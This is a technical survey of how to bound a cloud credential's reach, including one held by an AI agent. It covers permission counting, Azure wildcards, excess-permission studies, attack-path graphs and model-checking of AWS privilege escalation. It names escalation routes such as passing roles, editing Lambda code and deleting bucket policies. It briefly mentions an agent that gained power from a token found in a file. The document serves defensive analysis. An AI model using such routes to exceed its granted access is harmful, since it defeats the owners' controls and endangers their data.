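Eiers and colleagues note that removing `GetObject` visibly lowers the count, while removing a minor action such as `DescribeJob` leaves it at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. Quacky's count therefore distinguishes these two actions, which a simple count of actions doesn't. But the correction lowered Quacky's count by only a fifth, even though it removed the ability to read customers' files. The changes that AWS kept had multiplied the count by about 4 × 10⁶⁶, probably because some of the added actions apply to files, whose names can be much longer than bucket names.

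Quacky can also count only existing resources if the user supplies a list of them. For `report-agent`, this would give numbers like the five pairs above. Reading an old report and deleting the only copy of a table would still each count as one. The possible loss depends on what the table contains and whether anyone can restore it, which a policy doesn't specify.

AWS decides whether a policy is public by counting the network addresses that requests could come from. This avoids the problem of imaginary names because IPv4 has only 2³² addresses. The threshold is 2²⁴, or 1/256 of them. A large count means that many outsiders may have access, but it doesn't measure what they could do. D'Antoni and colleagues, who developed the count, decided against adapting Quacky's method. Quacky took more than 100 seconds on average for simple policies on virtual machines, while their application allows three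 seconds, and its model counter didn't support the bit operations that Zelkova uses for addresses.

*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) criticizes static measures for leaving out the circumstances in which a policy operates. Those circumstances matter for ranking risks, because a broad policy on a role that nobody can use is less urgent than a narrower one on a busy server. Leaving them out helps when bounding what an agent could do, because the result then doesn't depend on how the credential's previous holders behaved.

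### How far an Azure wildcard spreads

Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, measures how far apart the actions are that one wildcard covers. (RBAC stands for role-based access control, Azure's permission system.) His tool, Belshazaar, first expands the wildcard into a list of actions. An Azure role definition contains allowed actions and exceptions called NotActions. If L(*w*) is the set of real actions that pattern *w* matches, an allowed pattern *A* with exceptions n₁, …, nₘ leaves

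P(A) = L(A) \ (L(n₁) ∪ … ∪ L(nₘ)).

For example, `Microsoft.AAD/*` with exceptions for all its read and delete actions leaves five actions, which the tool prints by name.

Parisel then arranges the actions in a tree. The path for `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/start/action` runs from the root to "Microsoft", then to "Compute", and so on down to the last word. "Compute" is a resource provider, the part of Azure that manages one group of services. The distance between two actions is the depth of the last point that their paths share, and the diameter of a set is the smallest distance between any two of its actions. Contrary to what the names suggest, larger values mean that the actions are more closely related. A diameter of 1 means that two of the actions have only "Microsoft" in common, while a set of actions from one resource provider has a diameter of at least 2.

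Customers who define their own Azure roles can put an asterisk in the middle of a word, which Microsoft doesn't do in its built-in roles. The pattern `Microsoft.Aut*s/delete` allows deleting certificates in Automation as well as administrators in Authorization, though it might look like it covers only authorization. To find more such patterns, Parisel started with all 15,481 Azure actions officially listed as of 6 June 2025. For each action, a program generated 40 patterns by replacing part of the name with an asterisk, then altered them over ten rounds, keeping those that spread furthest.

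For about half of the actions, the program found a pattern that crossed from one resource provider to another. Almost all the rest had a diameter of 2, and fewer than 3% had a diameter of 3 or more. These figures describe the widest patterns a deliberate search could find. Parisel didn't examine any customer's roles, so the figures don't show how many of the wildcards in those roles cross between providers.

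He also notes that the method doesn't model the effect on security. The pattern `Microsoft.Operat*s/read` has a diameter of 1, the widest in his results, but allows only reading. `Microsoft.Compute/*` counts as narrower because it stays inside one resource provider, but it allows every operation there, including deleting virtual machines and their disks. An administrator can use the diameter to find wildcards that cover more than their author intended, but the expanded list of actions is a better guide to what a credential could destroy.

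### How much excess there is in practice

Many published figures come from companies with something to sell. Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite an estimate that about 82% of enterprises have had security problems from misconfigured policies, and another that puts the losses at over $5 trillion. The first comes from a trade magazine and the blog of DuploCloud, and the second from a 2020 report by DivvyCloud. Both companies sold software for managing cloud systems. The figures also cover misconfiguration in general, so they don't show how many permissions go beyond what a program needs.

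Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured excess permissions more directly with PrivLess, a tool that compares an application's policy with its source code. In October 2025, they searched GitHub for serverless applications, which run as short functions on servers that the cloud provider manages. They kept repositories that had at least ten stars and used the Serverless Framework, a common deployment tool. The final sample contained 789 AWS applications with 1,293 functions.

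For each function, PrivLess traces the calls to AWS in the code and looks up the permission that each call requires. Because this can miss required permissions, such as those for writing logs, the tool adds back some that the developer had granted, if they belong to a service that the function visibly uses and meet two further tests. The excess is G \ R, where G is the set of granted permissions and R is the set that the function requires. CIEM tools calculate their gap in the same way, but use logs instead of code.

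PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. The averages were about 683 granted and 2.4 required according to the paper's results section, but 419 and 1.55 according to its introduction. The researchers calculate that developers could remove 99.65% of the permissions across all the applications.

Most of that last figure comes from the 184 applications with a wildcard in their actions. They held about 98% of all granted permissions, because a single `s3:*` grants every storage action. The other 605 applications averaged about 15 permissions each, and the researchers say 62% of those could be removed.

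The paper's counting method also inflates some of its reductions. One case study is a photo-management application with 18 functions that share one policy of 29 actions, which the paper counts as 18 × 29 = 522 granted permissions. PrivLess removes seven face-recognition actions that no function calls and leaves the other 22 available to every function. The paper reports a cut from 522 to 22, or 95.8%, but counting the 22 actions once per function, as before, gives 396 permissions and a reduction of 24%.

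The counts cover actions but not resources, and 354 of the applications had a policy with a lone asterisk in the resource field. A function that needs to read one table but is allowed to read every table in the account could therefore count as having no excess permissions.

The paper's abstract also reports that 18.8% of applications hold unnecessary permissions for privilege escalation, which means using existing permissions to obtain others. According to the results section, 93 applications had escalation permissions and 19 required them. But 93 of 789 is 11.8%, and the paper doesn't say which smaller group the 18.8% refers to. If the two counts are right, at least 74 applications, or 9.4%, had escalation permissions without needing any. PrivLess categorizes permissions mainly by keywords in their names, so the figure doesn't show that an attacker could have completed an escalation in each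 of these applications. Another 12 applications could interfere with security monitoring, for example by switching off the activity log, and none of them needed to.

The sample may not represent companies' production systems. It consists of public code that uses one deployment tool, and at least one of the five case studies is a starter template that developers copy and adapt. The researchers also left out most of the AWS applications they collected, because only 886 of the 2,244 in a supported programming language defined a policy that PrivLess could read.

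Reading the code accounts for rare jobs, since an annual task is in the source even if it hasn't run yet. It can still miss calls, as PrivLess does when they go through some third-party libraries or directly over the web. It also works less well for AI agents than for ordinary functions, because an agent chooses its calls as it works, and its code may contain only a general tool for sending any AWS command.

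Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran the case-study applications under both the original and the reduced policies to check that the reduced ones were sufficient. One of the five applications could not be deployed. Of 31 functions, 29 behaved the same under both policies in a local simulation of AWS, and 21 did on AWS itself. The researchers attribute only one failure to PrivLess wrongly removing a permission, which was needed for a call made through a third-party library, and most of the others to deployment problems. They also tried calls that the reduced policies were supposed to block, and AWS and the simulator denied every one.

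## How attack-path graphs follow one identity to another

A list of a credential's effective permissions can leave out its most dangerous use, because some permissions let their holder act as another identity. Suppose the `report-agent` role can also assume a `deploy` role that can delete the company's payroll table. The effective permissions of `report-agent` then include `sts:AssumeRole` on `deploy` (STS is the AWS service that issues temporary credentials), but no permission on the payroll table. Using `deploy` to reach the table would be privilege escalation.

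To find such routes, analysts draw an attack-path graph. Its nodes are identities and resources, and an edge from A to B means that whoever controls A can gain control of B or access it. *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025), from the security company SpecterOps, describes every edge in the company's graph tool, BloodHound, as one-way, pointing in the direction of access. The edge from `report-agent` to `deploy` therefore doesn't let `deploy` act as `report-agent`.

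### Which permissions create an edge

The monitoring company Datadog maintains a public catalogue of ways to escalate privileges in AWS, which it calls paths. Each path is a permission, or a combination of permissions, that lets one principal gain another's access or widen its own. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) sorts the paths into five categories.

| Category | What the holder can do | Example |
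|---|---|---|
| self-escalation | change its own permissions | `iam:CreatePolicyVersion` on a policy attached to the holder |
| principal access | gain access to another identity directly | `iam:CreateAccessKey` on another user |
| new PassRole | create a program or machine that runs as another role | `iam:PassRole` with `ec2:RunInstances` |
| existing PassRole | change a program that already runs as another role | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` |
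| credential access | read a place where someone may have left a credential | `lambda:ListFunctions` |

Assuming a role, as `report-agent` can do with `deploy`, fits the description of principal access. The two PassRole categories exist because AWS services often run a customer's programs under a role. The permission `iam:PassRole` lets a principal choose which role a service uses. Someone who can start a virtual machine under a role and run code on it can therefore do whatever that role can do. The role must already trust the virtual machine service and have an instance profile, the wrapper AWS uses to attach a role to a machine. If no role in the account meets both requirements, `iam:PassRole` and `ec2:RunInstances` create no edge.

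Prerequisites like these make it hard to derive edges from a policy. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of a principal allowed to change the code of every Lambda function in an account. If the account has no functions, the permission has no effect. If the functions run without a role, changing their code gives the principal no AWS permissions. If they have roles but none is an administrator, the principal can gain those roles' permissions without directly becoming an administrator. The new code also executes only if something runs the function, which the principal can do itself if it also holds `lambda:InvokeFunction`.

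An edge can appear without any change to the principal's policies. If a developer creates a function that runs as an administrator, everyone who could already change function code may gain a route to administrator access.

An edge also disappears when one of its conditions no longer holds. IAM-Deescalate, a tool from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds deny statements to break edges that lead to administrators. In Unit 42's example, role B can take over user C either by creating an access key for C or by changing C's login password. The tool denies both actions, because denying only one would leave the edge in place.

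### Computing the reachable identities

Once a program has the edges, finding every identity that a credential can come to act as is simple. Let *p* be the credential's own identity and N(*q*) the set of identities that *q* can act as in one step. The program computes

```
S₀   = {p}
Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∪ (every identity in N(q), for every q in Sᵢ)
```

and stops when a round adds nothing new. The last set is the S(*c*) from the definition of extended reach.

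The procedure always ends, because each round except the last adds at least one identity and a company has a finite number of them. Two roles that can assume each other don't make it run forever, since adding an identity again changes nothing. A program that records which identities it has visited follows each edge at most once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the edges takes much longer, because the program has to evaluate policies for each possible edge.

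In the example, `report-agent` has five effective pairs on the sales tables when its session has no policy. The `deploy` role's policy allows reading and deleting all three sales tables and `payroll`, which makes eight pairs. The organisation's ban on deleting `sales-orders` also applies to `deploy`, leaving it with seven.

| Action and table | `report-agent` | `deploy` | Extended reach, no session policy | Extended reach, with session policy |
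|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GetItem`, `sales-reports` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `GetItem`, `sales-archive` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `GetItem`, `sales-orders` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `GetItem`, `payroll` | no | yes | yes | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-reports` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-archive` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `DeleteTable`, `sales-orders` | no | no | no | no |
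| `DeleteTable`, `payroll` | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pairs | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The program starts with S₀ = {`report-agent`} and adds `deploy` in the first round. Since `deploy` can't act as anyone else, the second round adds nothing and the program stops. The extended reach is a union because the agent's original credential still works after it has assumed `deploy`. Here `deploy` already has every pair that `report-agent` has, so the union contains 7 pairs, two more than the direct reach. Both of the new pairs concern payroll. (The counts cover only actions on tables and leave out `sts:AssumeRole` itself.)

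With the session policy, the reach stays at 3. The policy allows only `GetItem` on `sales-*`, so AWS refuses the session's request to assume `deploy`, and the program finds no identity beyond `report-agent`. This assumes that `deploy`'s trust policy names the role `report-agent` or the account. An analyst should check that it doesn't name the session itself or everyone, because within one account such a grant can bypass a session policy, as it did for the archive table.

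Adding `sts:AssumeRole` on `deploy` to the session policy would raise the reach from 3 to 7. A session policy limits only its own session, so the new `deploy` session would start without it.

### Working backwards from a resource

The same procedure runs in reverse. Starting from a resource, a program can collect every identity with direct access, then every identity that can act as one of those, and so on. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) gives an example with a storage bucket that only one role, S3 Access Role, can open directly. An intermediate role can assume S3 Access Role, an initial role can assume the intermediate one, and a starting user can assume the initial role. Datadog lists all four identities as having access to the bucket.

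IAM Access Analyzer's internal findings for `payroll` would list `deploy` but not `report-agent`. Following the graph backwards from `deploy` would add `report-agent`.

### When two identities together can do more

The procedure can miss a route if a program draws each edge from only one identity's permissions. Suppose the role `report-agent` can change a function's code but can't run it, while the role `deploy` can run the function but can't change its code. If nothing else runs the function, neither role has an edge to the role the function runs under. But an agent that holds both can reach that role by changing the code with `report-agent` and running it with `deploy`.

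To catch such cases, a program can pool the permissions of all the identities it has found so far:

```
Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∪ {q : the combined permissions of Sᵢ are enough to act as q}
```

This version ends for the same reason, but the program has to look for new edges in every round instead of drawing them all beforehand. Datadog Security Labs allows for pooling in its catalogue. A permission that only helps an attacker find a target, such as listing the available roles, doesn't count as required for a path, because the attacker may have obtained it from another principal.

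A fixed graph represents permissions to edit policies less well, because using them changes the effective permissions the edges are based on. If an identity can grant itself every permission, a tool can treat it as an administrator. For an identity with narrower editing rights, the tool has to search through sequences of policy changes to find out what the identity can do.

### How four tools decide on an edge

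Tools differ mainly in what they check before they report that one identity can reach another.

| Tool | What it connects | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| PMapper | users and roles | a local simulation of the policies |
| Cloudsplaining | nothing, since it builds no graph | each policy separately, against known dangerous permissions |
| AWSHound, with BloodHound | identities and resources | effective permissions, computed from the collected policies |
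| Neph | whatever its user loads | shared properties, with a simulation to confirm an action |

PMapper, short for Principal Mapper, is the oldest of the graph tools in the table. DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a description written for the hacker conference, explains that a query about a principal also covers every principal it can pivot to. PMapper marks a user or role as an administrator if it can effectively call any operation on any resource, then looks for non-administrators with a route to one. Steringer's *Tool Release* (2021) announced a version that accounts for organisation-wide policies, permissions boundaries and session policies. tecRacer's *Map out your IAM with PMapper* (2021) shows a complete run, in which PMapper worked through one AWS service at a time and produced a graph with 153 nodes and 303 edges.

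Cloudsplaining, a tool from Salesforce, looks for policies that grant more than they need to, for example by allowing an action without limiting the resources it applies to. It examines policies one at a time, so it can miss a path that depends on several of them. *IAM Vulnerable*, a 2021 comparison of four tools by the security testing firm Bishop Fox, describes a principal that gets `iam:PassRole` from one policy and `ec2:RunInstances` from another. Cloudsplaining misses this escalation because neither policy looks like one on its own, while PMapper combines the policies and finds it. Cloudsplaining also raises false alarms when a second policy denies what the first allows.

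AWSHound collects data from AWS for BloodHound. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduced the tool in August, says the tool draws an edge only if the principal's effective permissions allow the action after organisation-wide policies and permissions boundaries are applied. In one example, the role `ci-deploy-role` has a policy allowing it to create Lambda functions, change their code and pass any role, which together would let it create a function that runs as an administrator. But the role's permissions boundary doesn't include `iam:PassRole`, so it can't pass any role, and AWSHound leaves out the edge.

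The boundary closes the path only for new functions. It still allows `ci-deploy-role` to change the code of existing ones. If one of them already runs as an administrator and something invokes it, `ci-deploy-role` can reach administrator access without passing a role. SpecterOps concludes that the path isn't there, but elsewhere in the same post calls changing a function's code one of the shortest routes to another role in AWS.

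AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but BloodHound follows only 36 of them when it searches for paths. The others record facts that are useful but don't let an attacker move to a new position. For example, `AWS_Trusts` means that a role's trust policy names a principal, while `AWS_CanAssumeRole` means that the principal's own policies also allow it to assume the role. Of the two, BloodHound follows only `AWS_CanAssumeRole`.

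Some of AWSHound's edges represent a combination of permissions. A principal that is allowed to create roles, attach policies to them and assume roles can make itself an administrator, although each permission may be harmless alone. AWSHound draws a single edge from such a principal to the whole account and lists the permissions behind it, so readers don't have to spot the combination themselves.

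SpecterOps reports that AWSHound processed an organisation of over 500 accounts in around 15 minutes, producing a graph of about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. This graph is far larger than tecRacer's, partly because it includes resources as well as identities. But AWSHound covers only nine kinds of AWS data, and DynamoDB isn't among them. Its graph should connect `report-agent` to `deploy`, but it would not contain the payroll table. To compute the extended reach, an analyst would take the identities from the graph and work out their permissions on the tables separately.

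SpecterOps also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) presents a paid version of BloodHound for AWS, though AWSHound itself is free and open source.

Neph leaves more of the decision to the analyst. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* (2025) introduces it as an alpha release. Neph draws basic edges from shared properties, such as a policy's attachment to a role. If a trust policy names a principal but also contains conditions, Neph can draw a "lead", an edge marking a connection for the analyst to check. The analyst can then simulate the request under all the relevant policies, and Neph can add an edge based on the result. In the post's worked example, the analyst sets aside principals whose only risky permission is `iam:PassRole`, because using it takes more work. This keeps the graph readable, but anyone bounding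 a credential's reach would have to put those principals back.

### False edges

A tool that ignores part of a policy can report a path that nobody could use. Bishop Fox included test cases for this error in a deliberately insecure AWS setup. One role may edit policies only if its session began before 1 January 2020, a condition that no new session can meet. Flagging this role as a risk would therefore be wrong, but none of the four tools in the 2021 comparison evaluated conditions automatically.

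As with a single policy, ignoring the condition on a deny statement can also hide real access, so the graph is missing an edge.

A graph builder can't evaluate every condition in advance, because some depend on facts that exist only when a request arrives, such as the caller's network address. AWSHound treats these conditions as unknown. It keeps allow statements it can't rule out and drops deny statements it can't confirm, so its errors on unknown conditions are mostly false edges. This is the safer choice for bounding a credential's reach. It makes an exception for encryption keys, assuming no access when it can't collect a key's policy. It also draws no edges to keys in other accounts.

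The graph keeps the conditions visible on its edges. In a SpecterOps demonstration, a user in a development account can reach the organisation's management account. The first step works only on functions with a certain tag, and later steps require a secret identifier or a tag on the principal. Each condition looks like sensible protection on its own. The graph shows the order in which an attacker would have to satisfy them, but it doesn't prove that a particular agent could satisfy them all.

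A mistake about a single edge has a larger effect in a graph than in a list of permissions. A false edge to `deploy` adds `deploy` and everything it can reach to the result. A missing edge leaves all of that out, and the analyst sees no sign that anything is absent.

### How many paths the tools know

Because the policy language has fixed rules, a solver can prove that a policy allows no request of a certain kind. An attack-path graph offers no comparable guarantee, because a tool can look only for ways of turning permissions into access that people have already discovered. Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs described 21 such paths in 2018, Bishop Fox's test setup contained 31 by 2021, and Datadog Security Labs' catalogue listed 65 when it launched in December 2025.

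The tools haven't kept up with the known paths. In 2021, the four that Bishop Fox compared supported between 14 and 22 of the 31 paths. None of the open-source tools that Datadog evaluated detected 27 of its 65 paths, or about 42%. Datadog says this is because some projects no longer have maintainers and the remaining developers don't always hear of new research. Some of the missing paths closely resemble known ones. Tools already checked whether a principal could pass a role to CloudFormation, AWS's service for creating resources from a template, but nobody had documented the equivalent path for a feature that applies one template to many accounts.

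Art, who wrote the catalogue, has since reported over a dozen new paths in *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026). He had language models propose candidates, then ran fixed tests to discard those that didn't work. The abstract doesn't give a new total. Datadog's *Pathfinding Labs* offers more than 100 practice environments, but this isn't a count of paths, since some environments combine several steps or show other kinds of misconfiguration. Datadog built an environment for each path and ran a script to confirm that the path works, which strengthens the catalogue.

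A later benchmark, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), reports results for each of five scanners run in a test account in April. Its author also wrote cloud-audit, one of the five, and took 25 of the 57 paths from that tool's catalogue. He discloses this and gives separate results for the 32 paths from Bishop Fox. The last column below counts the five paths that his table classifies as role assumption.

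| Scanner | All 57 paths | 32 paths from Bishop Fox | 5 role-assumption paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 28 | 4 |
| Prowler | 37 | 31 | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| PMapper | 19 | 14 | 4 |
| CloudFox | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Prowler leads on the neutral paths, while cloud-audit leads overall because it detected all 25 of its own. The order changes again for role assumption, the step that connects `report-agent` to `deploy`. PMapper found four of these five paths, including both chains of several roles, and Prowler missed both chains. CloudFox is also credited with four, but it lists which roles trust whom and leaves the analyst to work out the paths. Four of the five role-assumption paths come from cloud-audit's catalogue, so this column isn't neutral either.

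The benchmark gives scanners credit for detecting a path even when the path may not work. Prowler gets credit for two paths in which a principal can change a role's permissions but can't assume that role. Cloud-audit loses two points because its author designed it to suppress such cases. A scanner that flagged every risky permission would score well but be tiring to use.

Results for the same tool also vary between tests. Bishop Fox credited PMapper with finding 22 of 31 paths in 2021, and Unit 42 reported 77% for a set of 31, but in the 2026 benchmark it found 14 of 32. The Bishop Fox and haitmg.pl tables disagree about PMapper on 10 of the 31 paths they share, although the tested versions are close. This may be partly because haitmg.pl searched each tool's output for the names of resources and methods, which he says produces noise. PMapper's age is also a practical problem, since its last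 release was in January 2022 and it doesn't run on Python 3.10 or later.

Coverage has probably improved since Datadog's test. Prowler now documents a graph feature whose queries are based partly on Datadog's catalogue. The version that haitmg.pl tested already had this feature, but his account of Prowler's results mentions only its ordinary policy checks, so his benchmark may understate what Prowler can find.

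### Credentials left where others can read them

Most of these graphs also leave out edges that depend on a stored credential, because access policies don't show which files or settings contain one. Permission to read a file or setting leads to another identity only if someone has left a credential inside. The PocketOS agent, for example, gained its power by reading a file that contained a token. Datadog's catalogue has a category for this, credential access, but the category was empty at launch because the author was unsure whether it belonged there.

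AWSHound records who can read a stored secret, but BloodHound doesn't follow that edge. SpecterOps explains that reading a secret doesn't always give the reader a new identity. AWSHound never collects the secrets themselves, or the environment variables of Lambda functions (values that a function's code reads when it runs), where developers often leave keys. If `report-agent` could read a stored password for an administrator's account, the path in the graph would end at the password.

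An analyst who wants a cautious bound can add edges by hand. For secrets, the analyst can find out which identity each readable credential belongs to, or treat its owner as reachable unless someone can rule it out. For roles, the analyst can count every role that an identity may pass to a service as reachable, whether or not anyone has documented a path through that service. This rule would also cover undiscovered paths of the new-PassRole type, since they all require `iam:PassRole`. Paths that modify an existing program have no permission in common, so the analyst still depends on the catalogue to find them.

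## Searching sequences of actions that change the policies

An attack-path graph goes out of date as soon as a credential's holder rewrites a policy, removes a limit or creates an identity. A program can account for these changes by searching sequences of actions and recomputing the effective permissions after each action.

### States, transitions and goals

A state is everything that determines which requests would succeed, including the policies, the identities that exist and the identities that the credential's holder controls. A transition is an action that turns one state into another. The goal is a condition that a state may meet, such as "the holder can read this bucket". If s₀ is the current state, a path to the goal is a sequence

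s₀ → s₁ → … → sₖ

in which the policies at each point allow the next action and sₖ meets the goal.

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example with one role and one bucket. The role `dept2/Admin` may perform any action with "Role" in its name on roles whose names begin with `dept2/`, except on itself. The bucket `classified` has a policy that lets roles whose names begin with `dept1/` read its files and denies read access to everyone else. Neither policy lets `dept2/Admin` read the files, but someone with that role's credential can read them in five steps.

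| Step | Acting as | What changes | Can the holder now read the bucket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| create a role, `dept2/new` | `dept2/Admin` | a new identity exists | no |
| give `dept2/new` a policy that allows all storage actions | `dept2/Admin` | the new role has broad permissions | no |
| assume `dept2/new` | `dept2/Admin` | the holder controls the new role | no |
| delete the bucket's policy | `dept2/new` | the deny statement is gone | yes |
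| read a file | `dept2/new` | nothing | yes |

Some graph tools would treat `dept2/Admin` as an administrator because it can create roles, write their policies and assume them. But a tool that then computed the new role's permissions under the existing policies would report that the role can't access the bucket, because the deny statement also covers `dept2/new`. The fourth step makes the bucket accessible by removing that statement.

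The procedure for computing the reachable identities is fast because it only adds to its set. This works if the system is monotonic, meaning that no action takes away the holder's ability to perform another. Shevrin and Margalit point out that AWS isn't monotonic, since an attacker may attach a policy that allows something new but also denies something that was possible before. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, a monotonic search stops after adding at most 100 facts. Without monotonicity, a search may have to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, which is more than 10³⁰.

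### Why no algorithm works for every system

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) addressed this problem long before cloud services existed. It represents a system as a table, called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. To change the table, a command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command checks that a program owns a file and then enters the right to read it in another program's row.

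Harrison and colleagues call entering a right in a cell that lacks it a leak. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can leak a given right. Leaks aren't always harmful, since sharing a file requires one, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the question. Otherwise the answer may be "unsafe" merely because an owner could share a file. The equivalent for a credential is to consider only actions by identities that its holder controls.

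"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether some sequence of commands will leak a right, meaning grant it where it was previously absent. The proof uses an access matrix to imitate an arbitrary Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol in that cell. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state. An algorithm that could detect leaks in every system could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

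An analyst can still settle individual cases, as the example with `dept2/Admin` shows. For some classes of systems, an algorithm always gives an answer.

| Restriction | How hard the question becomes |
|---|---|
| every command performs a single operation | decidable, but NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |
| no command creates anything | decidable, but PSPACE-complete |
| only the take-grant rules change rights | decidable in time proportional to the size of the system |

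NP-complete problems have solutions that a program can check quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find them in every case. When each command performs only one operation, no command can both create a subject and give it a distinguishing right, so creating more than one subject never helps. Harrison and colleagues use this to show that the shortest leaking sequence has at most about *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) steps, for *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects. They admit that such systems aren't very realistic. AWS isn't one of them, since a single call creates a role and sets its trust policy.

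Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in this part of the 1976 paper. The proof assumes that deletions never matter, but under the paper's definition, deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. They repair the proof with a somewhat longer limit. They also propose asking whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, which is closer to what an analyst wants to know about a credential but is also undecidable in general.

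The take-grant model has a few fixed rules. Someone with the "take" right over X can copy any right that X holds, and someone with the "grant" right over X can give X any right they hold. Users may also create new objects and give up rights. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, contrasts the 1976 undecidability proof with a linear-time result that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published the same year. The question is easy to answer in the take-grant model because rights travel only along take and grant links. If everyone cooperates, a right can reach a user exactly when a chain of these links, in either direction, connects that user to someone who holds it. Creating objects never links two groups that were unconnected, so the number of new objects doesn't matter.

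Assuming a role in AWS resembles the take operation in the take-grant model, but that model has no equivalent of AWS's deny statements or conditions on names. Tools for AWS therefore simplify the problem instead by reserving a fixed number of places for new identities, stopping after a certain number of steps, or modeling only changes that add permissions. Fixing the number of places makes the number of states finite, so the problem becomes decidable. It can still be slow to solve, since it is PSPACE-complete even when nobody can create anything.

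### Turning an organisation into true-or-false variables

Shevrin and Margalit use model checking, a method for checking whether a system with finitely many states can ever enter a forbidden one. Every variable in their model of AWS is either true or false.

Names are the main obstacle, because an attacker can invent a new one for every role. But AWS's decision depends only on which patterns in the policies a name matches. In the `classified` example, the patterns that matter for roles are `dept1/*`, `dept2/*` and `dept2/Admin`. The model represents a role's name by three variables, one for each pattern. `dept1/Alice` and `dept1/Bob` have the same three values, so an attack that works with one also works with the other.

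Some combinations of values are impossible. For example, no name matches both `dept1/*` and `dept2/*`. An SMT solver finds such conflicts in advance by comparing the patterns two at a time. This can miss conflicts that involve three patterns, although Shevrin and Margalit say that pairs are enough if the patterns contain asterisks but no question marks. Any name that matches `a*` and `*b` must also match `a*b`, but no comparison of two patterns reveals this. The model could therefore let an attacker create a role with an impossible name. This can only produce a false attack, and the program should detect the mistake when it fails to turn the values back into a name.

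Policies that an attacker edits are a similar problem, because the new text could be anything. The model assumes that an attacker would allow as much as possible, so each policy needs only three states: original, updated and deleted. An updated policy allows every request, and a deleted one has no effect:

```
policy allows = not deleted ∧ (updated ∨ an original allow statement matches)
policy denies = not deleted ∧ not updated ∧ an original deny statement matches
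```

Each modelled action has a rule that determines the next state. Writing a role's policy marks that policy as updated and leaves the others unchanged. Creating a role activates one of the reserved places, and assuming a role adds it to a list of identities the attacker controls. The actions include those in Gietzen's 2018 catalogue of escalation methods, as well as removing permissions boundaries and detaching organisation-wide policies.

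Where the model lacks information, it usually makes the assumption that gives the attacker more access. Like AWSHound, it keeps allow statements with unknown conditions and drops deny statements with unknown conditions. It also assumes that the attacker can log in to any virtual machine, because it doesn't include network rules. It leaves out session policies because someone assuming a role has no reason to limit their own session. But an agent's session may already have a session policy, as with `report-agent`, and the model would then overstate what the agent can do.

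The property to check is that the attacker never reaches a chosen target, such as reading a file in `classified`. The program looks for a violation in one step, then in two, and so on. For *k* steps, it asks a SAT solver whether this formula can be true:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Goal(sₖ).

If the solver finds a solution, its values give a counterexample that lists every action in order, the identity that performs it and the resource it affects. An analyst can then see which policy to change. If the user leaves the starting identity open, the solver looks for one from which an attack is possible. The program can exclude each attack it finds and search again for others.

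### Results at a large bank

Shevrin works at Citi, and the data came from a large financial institution with nearly 100 AWS accounts. In the first test, the researchers planted attacks of one to five steps in accounts with 200 to 700 resources. The model checker found each attack within 38 seconds on a laptop. A version that kept names as text was slower in every case and often failed to finish within 20 minutes.

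The second test searched several accounts at once for a planted two-step attack, with no starting identity specified. The accounts averaged about 200 resources each.

| Accounts searched | Time to find the attack |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 seconds |
| 10 | 63 seconds |
| 20 | 84 seconds |
| 40 | 149 seconds |
| 80 | 389 seconds |

According to the paper's abstract, the program can search tens of accounts with hundreds of resources in under a minute. The single-account times support that figure, but among the multi-account searches, only the one with five accounts finished within a minute. All the timed searches ended when they found an attack. If there is no attack, the program has to rule out attacks of every length up to its step limit, and the researchers didn't time this.

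They then gave the tool to a security team, which submitted 141 requests about the bank's pre-production accounts. The tool found attacks for 99 of them. About 60% of the results had a single step, meaning the identity already had access to the target, sometimes on purpose. Only two results had five steps. The researchers estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. In one case, somebody had copied a policy from another account without changing the account numbers, so its deny statement had no effect in the new account.

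### Planning an attack

*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) treats the search as an AI planning problem. A planner takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. AI planning long predates language models and doesn't use them.

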